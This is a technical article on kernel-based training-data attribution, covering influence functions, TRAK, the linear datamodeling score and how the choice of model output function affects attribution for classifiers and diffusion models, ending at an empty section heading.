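# Choosing the Model Output Function in Kernel-Based Data Attribution

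## Training-data attribution, the TRAK score and diffusion models

Training-data attribution traces a machine-learning model's behaviour back to the examples it learned from. Given a trained model and one of its outputs, such as a classifier's label for a photograph or a generated image, an attribution method scores each training example by how much it contributed to that output. Engineers use the scores to find mislabelled or poisoned data and to debug odd predictions. For image generators, another motive is fair payment or credit for artists whose work was in the training set, as *Intriguing Properties of Data Attribution on Diffusion Models* (Zheng, Pang and colleagues, 2023) notes.

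A training example's contribution to a model's output is usually defined counterfactually. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, asked how the model's predictions would change if a given training point had not been there. This differs from looking for training examples that resemble the output, as an experiment in *TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) shows. They fine-tuned a small language model on short abstracts, then fine-tuned it again without some of them and checked which questions it could still answer. Leaving out the abstracts that state the relevant facts cut accuracy by 12%, while leaving out those picked by their attribution method cut it by 34%, even though the method was worse than a standard text-search baseline at finding abstracts that state the fact.

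In symbols, let S be a training set of n examples z_1, …, z_n, and let θ(S) be the parameters (the network's adjustable weights) that training on S yields. Let f(z; θ) be a single number that one reads off the model for an example z, for instance its loss on z. The effect of z_i on z is then

f(z; θ(S)) − f(z; θ(S without z_i)).

A positive value means that the presence of z_i pushed f up. The same definition covers groups: remove them all, retrain once, and compare.

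Taken literally, this means one training run per example. Even for a toy dataset like CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, that would be 50,000 runs. Sampling helps somewhat. The datamodels method of Ilyas and colleagues trains models on many random subsets and fits a linear regression that predicts f from the list of examples present. Park and colleagues treat it as a kind of oracle, but an accurate fit may take tens or hundreds of thousands of trained models. Researchers therefore want to estimate the effect of retraining from one or a few trained models.

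### Influence functions

The classical shortcut uses differentiation instead of deleting z_i. It calculates how the trained parameters shift when the weight of z_i in the training loss changes by a tiny amount.

The working object is the parameter gradient. The gradient ∇f(z) is a list with one entry per parameter, and each entry is the rate at which f(z) changes as that parameter changes. For a network with ten million parameters it is a list of ten million numbers. Writing L(z_i) for the training loss on example z_i, the influence of z_i on f(z) is

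∇f(z)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z_i).

Reading from the right, the formula starts with the gradient ∇L(z_i), which points in the direction that would make the model fit z_i worse. Training on z_i moves the parameters the opposite way, so removing it shifts them along ∇L(z_i). The size of the shift depends on the other training points through the Hessian H, the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss, which measures how sharply that loss curves in each direction. Multiplying by the inverse of H makes the shift larger in directions where the loss is nearly flat and smaller where it curves sharply. Koh and Liang describe this factor as the "resistance" of the other training points to the removal. Finally, the product with ∇f(z) converts the shift in parameters into a shift in f.

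Removing one of n examples changes its weight by −1/n, so the product divided by n estimates f after removal minus f before, the reverse of the order used above. Papers differ on this order. *Attributing HOW, Not Just WHICH* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) states the formula for diffusion models "up to sign and dataset-size conventions", and it is sensible to read the formula that way in other papers too.

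The derivation assumes that the parameters are at the exact minimum of a strictly convex loss (one shaped like a single bowl). When this holds, the estimate is very good. For logistic regression on handwritten digits, Koh and Liang found that the predicted changes closely matched the actual changes after retraining. Deep networks have non-convex losses, and training usually stops before any minimum. Forming and inverting H also takes on the order of np² + p³ operations for p parameters, which is infeasible when p is in the millions.

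### The TRAK score

TRAK (Tracing with the Randomly-projected After Kernel) starts from the observation that leave-one-out effects are easy to estimate in logistic regression. Park and colleagues therefore turn the network into a logistic regression and do the attribution there. Computing the score takes three steps.

The first step is to linearise. Let θ̂ be the trained parameters. Near θ̂, a first-order Taylor expansion gives

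f(z; θ) ≈ f(z; θ̂) + ∇f(z; θ̂)ᵀ(θ − θ̂).

The right-hand side is linear in θ, so the network has become a linear model whose input is the gradient ∇f(z; θ̂) instead of the image z. For a classifier, Park and colleagues take f to be the margin, the log-odds of the correct class. The usual classification loss then equals log(1 + exp(−f)), the loss of logistic regression, so training the linearised network is logistic regression on gradients. Two examples are similar in this model when their gradients have a large inner product, which is the "kernel" in the name.

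Those gradients are far too long to work with, so the second step is to project them. Draw a random matrix P with p rows and k columns, where k is much smaller than p, fill it with independent standard normal numbers, and set

φ(z) = Pᵀ∇f(z; θ̂).

The projected gradient φ(z) has only k entries; Zheng and colleagues use k = 4,096 for their diffusion models. The projection mixes millions of coordinates at random, but the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma (1984) guarantees that it roughly preserves inner products, up to a common scale, with high probability. This is enough because, if one trains by gradient descent in very small steps and treats the gradients as fixed, the equations for how the outputs evolve depend on the gradients only through their inner products.

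The third step applies a formula that statisticians have used since the early 1980s. Take a fitted logistic regression with inputs x_i, drop example i, and move the parameters by one Newton step, which is a jump to the minimum of the local quadratic approximation. Some algebra gives the resulting change in the output at x:

xᵀ(XᵀRX)⁻¹x_i (1 − p_i) / [1 − x_iᵀ(XᵀRX)⁻¹x_i · p_i(1 − p_i)].

Here X is the matrix whose rows are the inputs, p_i is the probability that the model gives the correct label of example i, and R is a diagonal matrix with entries p_i(1 − p_i). Park and colleagues found that neither R nor the denominator had much effect on the estimates, so they dropped both. With projected gradients in place of inputs, what remains is the TRAK score:

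τ(z)_i = φ(z)ᵀ (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹ φ(z_i) Q_i.

In this formula, τ(z)_i is the score of training example i for the output on z, and φ(z) and φ(z_i) are the projected gradients of f at those two examples. Φ is the n × k matrix whose rows are φ(z_1), …, φ(z_n). The kernel matrix ΦᵀΦ is only k × k and is the sum of the outer products φ(z_j)φ(z_j)ᵀ over the training set. Its inverse replaces the earlier H⁻¹ and, like it, gives less weight to directions in which many training gradients point.

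Q_i is the loss weight, the derivative of the training loss with respect to f at z_i. For the logistic loss, this is −(1 − p_i). Park and colleagues drop the minus sign so that a positive score marks an example that raises f. An example that the model classifies correctly with probability 0.99 gets a weight of 0.01, while one at 0.4 gets 0.6, sixty times as much. By the chain rule, ∇L(z_i) equals the derivative of L with respect to f, times ∇f(z_i), so apart from sign and scale, TRAK is an influence function with projected gradients and a middle matrix that takes less compute.

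Park and colleagues complete the method with two refinements. They first average over several models, each trained on a random subset of S, because two runs on the same data with different random seeds can behave quite differently, and no training example explains that difference. They then apply soft-thresholding, which moves every score towards zero by a fixed amount and sets the small ones to exactly zero, on the grounds that a given output tends to depend on few training examples.

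In *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong*, Tong, Zou and colleagues (2026) bounded the error from each of TRAK's approximations separately. The Newton step's error is smaller than the true influence by a factor of roughly √n, but the bound on the linearisation error is of the same order as the influence itself. Projection also adds substantial error when the projected dimension k is far below the number of parameters d. It shrinks the scores of related examples by a factor of about k/d, but those of unrelated examples by only about √(k/d), so projecting to fewer dimensions narrows the gap between them. Tong and colleagues conclude that TRAK does not preserve the exact ranking of training examples but does still separate very influential examples from barely influential ones. Their main theorems cover models with fewer parameters than training examples, unlike most networks that people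 apply attribution to, so the results are more useful for identifying where errors enter than for guaranteeing TRAK's accuracy.

More exact methods now exist. *MAGIC* (2025), by Ilyas and Engstrom, differentiates through the whole training run to get the exact influence of every example, and its predictions are close to perfect by standard metrics. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) estimates that computing one such derivative takes about as much compute as training the model, and each output under study needs its own derivative. Approximations that need less compute are therefore still useful. MAGIC also still requires the user to choose f, the scalar output function it differentiates.

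### The linear datamodeling score

Attribution scores are hard to check by deleting single examples, because removing one example among tens of thousands changes the model so little that the noise of retraining can hide the effect. Park and colleagues proposed a test with larger changes, the linear datamodeling score (LDS), which has become the standard metric. It tests how well the scores predict what happens when the model is trained on a subset of the data, where the prediction is the sum of the scores of the examples in that subset.

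Their protocol draws 100 random subsets, each half the size of the training set, and trains five models on each subset with different random seeds. For each test example z, they average f(z) over the five models for each subset and compute the Spearman correlation between these 100 averages and the 100 sums of scores. They then average the correlations over 2,000 test examples. Spearman correlation compares only rank orders, with 1 meaning the same order, 0 no relation and −1 the reverse order.

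Suppose the training set has four examples, A, B, C and D, with scores of 3, 1, 0 and −2 for some output, and that retraining on four half-size subsets gives the following invented results.

| Training subset | Sum of scores | Average f after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| A, B | 4 | 2.1 |
| A, C | 3 | 2.6 |
| B, D | −1 | 0.4 |
| C, D | −2 | −0.3 |

The scores rank {A, B} first and {A, C} second. The retrained models give the opposite order for those two and the same order for the rest. Two ranks are off by one each, so the sum of squared rank differences is 2, and the Spearman formula gives 1 − 6·2/(4·15) = 0.8. Multiplying all the scores by ten would not change this correlation, so TRAK can ignore positive constant factors. Flipping the sign of every score would change the correlation to −0.8.

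Actual LDS values are much lower. On CIFAR-10, TRAK with 20 trained models reached 0.271, against 0.037 for influence functions and 0.199 for datamodels built from 5,000 trained models. On QNLI, a question-answering task, TRAK with ten models reached 0.416, against 0.114 for influence functions and 0.344 for datamodels built from 20,000 models. Datamodels can overtake TRAK given more computation. The low scores for influence functions suggest that the good match on logistic regression does not carry over to deep networks, at least with the approximations that Park and colleagues tested.

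An LDS of 0.271 is better than it looks, because the realistic ceiling is below 1. Averaging five seeds leaves some training noise in the "true" outputs, and no attribution method can predict noise. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse, 2026) shows that with R seeds per subset, the Pearson correlation shrinks by a factor of √(1 + λ/R), where λ is the variance due to seeds divided by the variance due to the choice of subset. Spearman correlation shrinks in much the same way. The paper estimates λ at 3.43 for a small network on CIFAR-10 and at 0.19 for QNLI, so with five seeds even a perfect method would show a correlation of only about 0.77 on CIFAR-10, but 0.98 on QNLI. It is therefore fairly safe to compare two methods on the same retrained models, but not to compare LDS values across datasets or across papers that used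 different numbers of seeds.

Computing the LDS requires choosing a model output function f, because the LDS measures how well attribution scores predict the value of f on retrained models. A classifier has only a few obvious choices for f. The choice is less obvious for an image generator, because its output is a picture rather than a number.

### Diffusion models

A diffusion model generates images by learning to remove noise. The version that most attribution papers build on comes from Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*. Take a clean image x_0, choose a timestep t between 1 and T (they set T to 1,000), draw Gaussian noise ε of the same shape as the image, and mix the two:

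x_t = √ᾱ_t · x_0 + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε.

ᾱ_t follows a fixed schedule that falls from almost 1 at the first timestep to almost 0 at the last, so x_1 is the image with slight noise and x_T is nearly pure noise. The network ε_θ(x_t, t) takes the noisy image and the timestep and predicts the noise ε. To generate an image, the sampler starts from pure noise at t = T and works down to t = 1, subtracting a portion of the predicted noise at every step.

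Training minimises the average squared error of that prediction,

L_simple(x) = E ‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, t)‖²,

where the average E runs over random noise and over timesteps chosen uniformly. This is the simple loss, so called because Ho and colleagues got it by simplifying something else. The quantity one would ideally maximise is the log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the training images, but for a diffusion model it is intractable. The evidence lower bound (ELBO) is a computable quantity that never exceeds it. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) splits the negative of the ELBO into three terms: one that a suitable noise schedule makes negligible, one for reconstructing the image at the very end, and one that covers all the denoising steps. For the noise predictor, the denoising term is the squared error of the simple loss again, except that every timestep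 now has a weight:

β_t² / (2σ_t² α_t (1 − ᾱ_t)).

Here β_t is the variance of the noise added at step t, α_t is 1 − β_t, ᾱ_t is the product of α_1 through α_t, and σ_t² is the variance of the fresh noise that the generating process adds at step t. Setting all the weights to 1 gives the simple loss.

With the schedule of Ho and colleagues, and σ_t² equal to β_t (one of the two settings they tried), the weight is about 0.27 at t = 2 and about 0.0055 at t = 500, so the ELBO counts an error on an almost clean image about fifty times as heavily as an error halfway along. Ho and colleagues trained models both ways on CIFAR-10. Training on the bound gave slightly better likelihoods, but training on the simple loss gave far better images, with a Fréchet inception distance (a measure of how far generated images are from real ones, lower being better) of 3.17 against 13.51. *Demystifying Diffusion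 Objectives* (Shi and Titsias, 2025) reports that reweighted losses have been the norm for image diffusion ever since. It also proves that a broad class of these losses equals a weighted sum of likelihood bounds, up to a constant, so the simple loss is more closely related to likelihood than its origin suggests.

The attribution method carries over to diffusion models with little change. Zheng and colleagues compute the LDS for these models by training three networks per subset and recording each network's simple loss, the quantity minimised in training, on the image in question. Many other scalars would also work, including the error at a single timestep and the ELBO, which is closer to the model's log-likelihood for the image.

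The TRAK derivation holds for any model output function f as long as the training loss is a convex function of f. Many functions meet this condition, and Park and colleagues write that "the appropriate model output function to use will depend on the setting". Their rule of thumb is to choose f so that the linear approximation covers as much of the model's output as possible, but not too much, and they warn that using the training loss itself as f goes too far. For classifiers they chose the margin, which is undefined for a generated image because it has no correct class. Zheng and colleagues began with the simple loss, which is the training loss itself. They then found that D-TRAK, a variant of TRAK built on functions that the theory does not justify, predicted the simple loss of retrained models better than TRAK did with the simple loss as f. These results leave open which function to choose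 and what makes one choice better than another.

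## The places where a function enters the score

In TRAK, Park and colleagues use one output function f both to compute the scores and to judge them with the LDS. Papers on diffusion models often put different functions in different places, so "the output function" can mean several things. Most of the places are visible in the score formula:

τ(z)_i = φ(z)ᵀ (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹ φ(z_i) Q_i.

- The target function is what one measures on the retrained models when computing the LDS. It appears nowhere in the formula.
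- The query function supplies φ(z), its projected gradient at the example of interest.
- The training function supplies φ(z_i), its projected gradient at training example i, and comes with the loss weight Q_i.
- The kernel function supplies the rows of Φ, and so the kernel matrix.

A TRAK-style score normally uses the same feature function in the query, training and kernel places, though the algebra would allow three different ones. Terminology and notation vary between papers. *Influence Functions for Scalable Data Attribution in Diffusion Models* (Mlodozeniec, Immer and colleagues, 2024) calls the query function the "measurement function", while Zheng and colleagues print the target in bold to distinguish it from the functions inside a method.

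### The consistent choice

Once one has picked a target and a training loss, the chain rule determines what belongs in the other places. Suppose the target is f, and the training loss on each example depends on the parameters only through f, so that L = ℓ(f). For a classifier with the margin as f, ℓ(f) is log(1 + exp(−f)). Differentiating once gives

∇L = ℓ′(f) ∇f,

and differentiating again gives

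∇²L = ℓ″(f) ∇f ∇fᵀ + ℓ′(f) ∇²f.

The last term contains the second derivatives of the network itself. The Gauss–Newton approximation drops it, which costs nothing if f is linear in the parameters, as TRAK already assumes. Writing the Hessian as a sum over training examples absorbs the factor 1/n, and the influence formula becomes

∇f(z)ᵀ [Σ_j ℓ″(f_j) ∇f_j ∇f_jᵀ]⁻¹ ∇f_i ℓ′(f_i),

where f_i is short for f at training example i. The query function is therefore the target, the training gradient carries the weight ℓ′, and each outer product in the kernel matrix carries the weight ℓ″.

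Tong and colleagues write the general TRAK score in this form, with projected gradients and a leave-one-out correction in the denominator. The version people run replaces every ℓ″ with 1. For the logistic loss, ℓ″ is p(1 − p), and these values make up the matrix R that Park and colleagues left out. Results in their appendix suggest that R matters more than they imply in the main text. On CIFAR-2, a two-class subset of CIFAR-10, the LDS was 0.499 without R and 0.403 with it, so the less faithful formula did better. Removing the loss weight instead lowered the LDS to 0.391, and removing the kernel matrix lowered it to 0.056.

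### When f is the loss itself

If f = L, then ℓ is the identity function, so ℓ′ = 1 and ℓ″ = 0. The loss weight drops out, which does no harm because ∇f is already the training gradient. But with ℓ″ = 0, the Gauss–Newton matrix is also zero and has no inverse. Geometrically, linearising the loss turns it into a tilted plane, which has no minimum and so gives no solution for the retrained parameters.

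TRAK avoids this only because it has already replaced ℓ″ with 1. The matrix in the middle is then Σ_j ∇L_j ∇L_jᵀ, the empirical Fisher. Mlodozeniec and colleagues show that this matrix can also be derived legitimately, by linearising exp(−L) instead of L. Writing u for exp(−L), the loss is −log u, its second derivative in u is 1/u², and ∇u ∇uᵀ equals u² ∇L ∇Lᵀ, so the factors of u² cancel. The empirical Fisher is therefore the exact Hessian if exp(−L) is linear in the parameters. They regard this as a stricter condition than a linear network, which is all that the usual Gauss–Newton matrix needs. Using the loss as f in TRAK is therefore justified, but less strongly than using the margin.

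For a classifier, the candidate matrices are all sums of the same outer products ∇f ∇fᵀ with different weights, because ∇L = −(1 − p)∇f, where f is the margin and p is the probability the model gives the correct class. TRAK with the margin weights every example by 1, the Gauss–Newton matrix by p(1 − p), and the empirical Fisher by (1 − p)². A hard training example with p = 0.4 therefore counts the same as an easy one with p = 0.99 in TRAK's matrix, about 24 times as much in the Gauss–Newton matrix (0.24 against 0.0099), and 3,600 times as much in the empirical Fisher (0.36 against 0.0001). In a network that fits most of its training set well, a few badly fitted examples can dominate the empirical Fisher.

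### Matched and mismatched functions

For a given target and training loss, a set of functions is matched if it meets these conditions:

- The query gradient equals the gradient of the target at z, up to a factor that is the same for all training examples.
- The training gradient times its loss weight equals ∇L(z_i) for every training example, again up to a common factor.
- The kernel matrix approximates the curvature of that same training loss, by the derivation above or a similar one.

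A function is mismatched if it does not meet the condition for the place where it enters the score. Setting ℓ″ to 1 is a crude approximation but not a mismatch, because the gradients still come from a function that determines the loss.

By this definition, the margin is a matched choice for a classifier even when the target is the loss. At a given query example, ∇L(z) is just ∇f(z) times the number −(1 − p), which reverses and rescales all the scores for z together. Diffusion models are less forgiving. The simple loss and the negative ELBO weight the timesteps differently, so neither determines the other and their gradients generally point in different directions. The square function is further off. The squared error expands to

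‖ε − ε_θ‖² = ‖ε‖² − 2εᵀε_θ + ‖ε_θ‖²,

and the square function keeps only the last term. Two networks can predict noise of the same magnitude and make very different errors, so no loss weight can convert the gradient of the square function into the gradient of the simple loss.

The table sorts four methods by the function each uses. K-FAC influence, the method of Mlodozeniec and colleagues, skips the random projection and approximates the Gauss–Newton matrix layer by layer, using Kronecker-factored approximate curvature (K-FAC).

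| Method | Target | Query | Training (loss weight) | Kernel matrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRAK for classifiers | Margin | Margin | Margin (1 − p) | Margin gradients, ℓ″ set to 1 |
| TRAK with the diffusion loss | Simple loss | Simple loss | Simple loss (1) | Simple-loss gradients (empirical Fisher) |
| D-TRAK | Simple loss | Square function | Square function (1) | Square-function gradients |
| K-FAC influence with a substituted measurement | ELBO | Simple loss | Simple loss (1) | Gauss–Newton matrix of the whole predicted noise |

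TRAK is matched in both of its rows. K-FAC influence is mismatched only in the query place. D-TRAK is mismatched in every place except the target, which cannot be mismatched because the other choices are judged against it.

### Three experiments that are easy to confuse

Reports that "a different output function worked better" can describe quite different experiments.

One can change only the target, leaving the scores as they were and checking them against another measurement of the retrained models. The target is part of the evaluation, so it need not be related to how a method computes its scores. *Diffusion Attribution Score* (Lin, Tao and colleagues, 2024) derives its scores from the whole predicted noise but evaluates them against the simple loss to make the comparison with D-TRAK fair. *Nonparametric Data Attribution for Diffusion Models* (2025) uses the same target for a method outside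 the TRAK family. For classifiers, switching the target between margin and loss changes very little. The loss on an example always falls as its margin rises, so the switch reverses the ranking of the retrained models. After a change of sign, the LDS would be identical if it did not average over several seeds.

One can also change only the query function. Mlodozeniec and colleagues kept the training gradients and the curvature matrix the same and predicted changes in the ELBO from the gradient of the simple loss. This gradient predicted the changes better than the ELBO's own gradient did. The explanation has to involve the query gradient, since nothing else differed between the two runs.

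In D-TRAK, Zheng and colleagues replaced the simple loss with the square function in the query, training and kernel places together, but kept the simple loss as the target. The improvement in LDS does not show which replacement was responsible. The new query gradient might be a better predictor, or the new kernel matrix might be a better substitute for the curvature, and one of the changes might even have lowered the LDS while the others raised it by more. The result is also not evidence that the square function is a better thing to measure about an image, because nobody measured that function on the retrained models.

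*Concept-TRAK* (Park, Lai and colleagues, 2025) replaces the standard diffusion loss for both the query and the training examples, with a different loss for each. It aims to find the training images behind one element of a picture, such as a cartoon character, rather than the whole picture. The query loss is based on how the predicted noise changes when the character's name is in the prompt. The loss for the training examples is based on how the prediction would have to move to bring the output closer to the training image. If such a method does well, one would have to restore the standard loss separately for the query and for the training examples to learn which replacement helped.

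### When the output is a vector

So far f has been a single number. A classifier actually outputs one number per class (the logits), and a noise predictor outputs a whole image of noise, which for CIFAR-10 means 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers. The chain rule still applies. Let o be the output, with m entries, and let J be its Jacobian, the matrix with m rows in which each row is the parameter gradient of one entry. If L = ℓ(o), then

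∇L = Jᵀ∇ℓ(o), and the Gauss–Newton matrix is Σ_j J_jᵀ ∇²ℓ(o_j) J_j.

The loss weight is now a vector of m numbers, and the second derivative is an m × m matrix. For the squared error of a noise predictor, the weight is 2(ε_θ − ε) and the second derivative is twice the identity matrix. The true noise ε therefore appears in the training gradient but not in the curvature.

Turning the vector into a scalar s(o) gives the gradient Jᵀ∇s(o), a weighted combination of the rows of J, so the choice of scalar determines the weights. Zheng and colleagues point out that the gradients of the simple loss and the square function contain the same Jacobian and differ only in its multiplier, which is 2(ε_θ − ε) for the simple loss and 2ε_θ for the square function. They also tried the average of the predicted noise, which gives every entry the same weight.

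How much a scalar function loses depends on where it enters the score. In the training place, it loses nothing if the scalar is the loss, because the derivation needs only ∇L. It loses more in the kernel place, because the Gauss–Newton matrix uses all m rows of every Jacobian, while a scalar feature function contributes one outer product per training example. In their main experiments on CIFAR-2, Zheng and colleagues had 5,000 training images and projected gradients to 32,768 dimensions. A sum of 5,000 outer products has rank at most 5,000, so the kernel matrix cannot be inverted without first adding a small multiple of the identity, a step called damping. Mlodozeniec and colleagues found that TRAK and D-TRAK often fail altogether when the damping is too small.

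One way to handle the vector output of a classifier with c classes is to split the task into c² binary problems, but ImageNet's 1,000 classes would produce a million of them. Park and colleagues instead collapse the logits into one margin, which determines the loss exactly. They can do this because the correct label is known, even for test examples.

When an example contains several predictions, the sum of their margins doesn't determine the loss. For a language model that fills in masked words, TRAK adds up the margins of the masked tokens (words or pieces of words). Two tokens with margins of 0 and 0 have an average loss of 0.69, while margins of 5 and −5 have the same sum but an average loss of 2.51. Strictly speaking, TRAK therefore used a mismatched function before anyone applied it to diffusion models.

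Lin and colleagues keep the vector until the last step. They estimate how the whole predicted noise would change if a training example were absent, using a Jacobian for each example and the vector of errors as the loss weight, and then take the squared length of that change as the score. They object to the square function and similar scalars because individual entries of the noise can change a great deal while its overall size stays the same. This is a fair point, but the squared length is never negative, so it gives the size of an effect without its direction. The scores also don't add correctly, which matters because the LDS relies on sums of scores. If two training examples push the prediction in opposite directions, the effects of removing both would largely cancel, yet their scores still sum to a large positive number. Even so, the method scored higher than D-TRAK on the datasets they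 tried.

K-FAC influence uses the scalar loss for the training gradient and the full output vector only in the curvature. Computing 3,072 gradients for every noisy image would take too long, so Mlodozeniec and colleagues use random combinations of them. If η is a vector of independent standard normal variables, the average of (Jᵀη)(Jᵀη)ᵀ over many draws approaches JᵀJ, and each Jᵀη takes roughly one backward pass through the network. Each Jᵀη is still the gradient of a scalar, but the weights are redrawn at random each time, so on average no direction of the output is left out.

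## Margin or loss for classifiers, text models and image-text models

For a classifier, the margin and the loss are both matched choices, so we can't choose between them by matching alone. Park and colleagues chose the margin because it turns a problem with many classes into a single logistic regression, and because they expected it to behave more linearly than the loss. The reduction to logistic regression is algebraically exact, but the claim about linearity is partly empirical, and the evidence for it is weaker than TRAK's success might suggest.

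### From many classes to one logistic regression

Suppose a classifier has c classes and produces the logits o_1, …, o_c for an example whose correct class is y. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities, so the correct class gets

p = exp(o_y) / Σ_j exp(o_j).

Dividing p by 1 − p cancels the denominator. The margin is the logarithm of the ratio that remains:

f = log(p/(1 − p)) = o_y − log Σ_{j≠y} exp(o_j).

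All the wrong classes have merged into one opponent. Solving for p gives p = 1/(1 + exp(−f)), and substituting this into the cross-entropy loss, −log p, gives

L = log(1 + exp(−f)).

For any number of classes, this is the logistic regression loss, so TRAK's loss weight of 1 − p applies.

Every example in this regression has the same label, "correct". The input already contains the class information, because ∇f depends on which class is the right one. Without that, a logistic regression with only one label would be pointless. Park and colleagues note that the attribution formula uses the labels only through p, so giving every example the same label doesn't change the scores.

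The gradient of the margin also has a simple reading. Let q_j be class j's share of the probability that goes to wrong classes. Then

∇f = ∇o_y − Σ_{j≠y} q_j ∇o_j.

If the network gives a photograph of a cat probability 0.7 for cat, 0.27 for dog and 0.03 for everything else, the dog logit makes up 0.9 of what the formula subtracts. The gradient therefore mostly describes how to separate cats from dogs.

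When there are more than two classes, merging the wrong ones introduces an error into TRAK's linearisation. The shares q_j change with the parameters, so f is curved even if every logit is linear in the parameters, and the linearisation omits that curvature. This error doesn't arise with two classes, because the single wrong class always has a share of 1.

### Other functions of the same output

The table compares the margin with four alternatives. The gradients in the first three rows all point along the same line.

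| Function | Formula | Gradient | Determines the loss? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margin | log(p/(1 − p)) | ∇f | Yes |
| Loss | −log p | −(1 − p)∇f | Yes |
| Probability | p | p(1 − p)∇f | Yes |
| Raw logit | o_y | ∇o_y | Only for a binary classifier with one output |
| Lead over the runner-up | o_y minus the largest other logit | ∇o_y minus the runner-up's gradient | Only with two classes |

The raw logit is a poor choice when a model has several outputs. Logits of (5, 0, 0) give the first class a probability of 0.99 and logits of (5, 5, 5) give it 0.33, yet its raw logit is 5 in both cases. Adding the same number to all of a network's logits also changes the raw logit without changing any prediction.

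*Datamodels* (Ilyas, Park and colleagues, 2022) used the correct class's lead over the runner-up for its regressions. Park and colleagues regard this lead as an approximation to the log-odds margin. The approximation is good when one other class takes most of the remaining probability. Suppose the correct class's logit leads by 2. If only one other class has appreciable probability, p is 0.88 and the log-odds are also 2. If nine other classes tie for second, p is 0.45 and the log-odds are −0.2, although the classifier still gets the example right. With c classes, the two functions can differ by up to log(c − 1), which is 2.2 for ten classes and 6.9 for a thousand. The lead also has a kink wherever the runner-up changes, so its gradient can jump.

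The probability p is a valid output function for TRAK because −log p is convex in p. It equals exp(−L), the function whose linearisation yields the empirical Fisher. But with TRAK's simplification of setting ℓ″ to 1, the kernel matrix would weight each ∇f ∇fᵀ by p²(1 − p)². An example that the network gets badly wrong, with p = 0.01, would then count as little as one with p = 0.99.

### The argument from linearity

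Park and colleagues present the choice of f as a question of how much of the model to linearise. TRAK replaces f with a linear approximation in the parameters but keeps the exact formula that leads from f to the loss. At one extreme, f is the input and nothing is linearised. The Newton step then has to handle all the nonlinearity of the network, which is essentially what a Hessian-based influence function does. At the other extreme, f is the loss, so the approximation also linearises the step from margin to loss. They write that this "does not work well" because that step is highly nonlinear. Using the margin as f is a compromise that linearises the network, whose behaviour under retraining is hard to work out, but not the logistic curve, which is known exactly.

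An example with p = 0.99 has a margin of 4.6 and a loss of 0.01, and the slope of the loss with respect to the margin is −0.01. Suppose retraining without some of the data lowers the margin to 0, so that p falls to 0.5. The tangent to the loss curve predicts a new loss of 0.056, but the true loss is 0.69. Predicting the new margin correctly and then applying the logistic formula would give 0.69.

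"Linear" has two meanings in this argument. TRAK's Taylor expansion requires f to be roughly linear in the parameters. The LDS, which adds up the scores of the examples in a subset, requires f to be roughly linear in the training set, meaning that each example contributes a fixed amount to f regardless of which others are present. Neither property guarantees the other. In logistic regression, for example, the margin is exactly linear in the parameters, but if the training set contains two copies of an influential example, removing one may change the margin little while removing both changes it a lot. The published evidence that Park and colleagues cite for the margin concerns linearity in the training set.

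### Are margins linear in the training set?

The main experiment comes from Ilyas and colleagues, who trained 300,000 small networks on random halves of CIFAR-10. For each test image, they fitted a datamodel regression to predict the margin, which is the correct class's logit minus the highest other logit. They then drew new halves, trained 100 networks on each, and averaged the margins for each half. The predictions correlated with these averages at above 0.99.

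That figure pools thousands of test images, and some of the correlation comes from differences between them. An easy image has a high margin whichever subset the model is trained on, and the constant term in its regression captures this without using any information about the training data. Ilyas and colleagues also plotted three random images separately and still saw a clear linear relation. In a second experiment, they removed between 10 and 1,280 chosen training images, retrained, and compared the change in margin with the sum of the removed images' regression weights. This test is more convincing because the constant term cancels, and the correlation was still 0.96 on CIFAR-10 and 0.90 on a dataset of satellite photographs. Adding up individual effects therefore works well for margins, even for groups that were never removed together in the data used to fit the regression.

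None of this compares the margin with the loss. Ilyas and colleagues did compare output functions, but with a different test. They trained 200 networks on one fixed subset and checked whether the outputs for each image were normally distributed, reasoning that least-squares regression works best with normal noise. Correctness, probability and loss failed for almost every image, while the margin passed. The test measures variation between random seeds, not the response to a change in the data, and they describe passing it as neither necessary nor sufficient for a good fit. Not every candidate could have passed, because if the margin is normally distributed, a curved function of it such as the loss isn't.

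*Understanding Influence Functions and Datamodels via Harmonic Analysis* (Saunshi, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) gives a theoretical reason to prefer the margin. The paper treats a model's output as a function of which training examples are present and splits it into a constant, a contribution from each example, a contribution from each pair, and so on. It proves that the squared error of the best linear fit is exactly the sum of the squared coefficients for pairs and larger groups, so linear attribution works to the extent that these interactions are small.

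They then consider a test example that depends on a group of closely related training examples. Its probability of being classified correctly is a sigmoid (S-shaped) function of the share of the group that is present:

p = 1/(1 + exp(−α(share − β))).

Suppose the group has ten members, α is 20 and β is 0.5.

| Members removed | Margin | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0.99995 |
| 1 | 8 | 0.9997 |
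| 6 | −2 | 0.12 |

Removing one member lowers the probability by about 0.0003, so adding up six such effects predicts a fall of 0.002, but the actual fall is 0.88, about five hundred times as much. The margin falls by 2 for each member removed and by 12 for six. Saunshi and colleagues prove that if the sigmoid becomes a sharp threshold, a group's effect on the probability can exceed the sum of the individual effects by a factor that grows exponentially with the group's size.

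This explains how saturation can break additivity, but the margin in the example is linear only because the function inside the sigmoid was chosen to be linear. Whether real networks behave this way has to be tested. Saunshi and colleagues estimated the share of the margin that a linear fit leaves unexplained for 1,000 test examples. It was below 0.1 for almost half of them. The fit was best for examples that the networks got confidently right or confidently wrong, and much worse near the decision boundary.

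Their measure makes confident examples look more linear, though, because it divides the unexplained part by the average squared margin rather than by the variance of the margin. A test example with a mean margin of 10 and a standard deviation of 1 would score at most 1/101, or about 0.01, even if none of its variation were linear. Examples near the boundary have a mean margin close to 0, which doesn't lower their scores in this way, so the denominator alone could produce much of the pattern. The removal experiments of Ilyas and colleagues are better evidence for near-linearity. Both groups measured the lead over the runner-up, so applying their results to TRAK's margin also assumes that the two functions behave alike.

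### What the choice changes in the score

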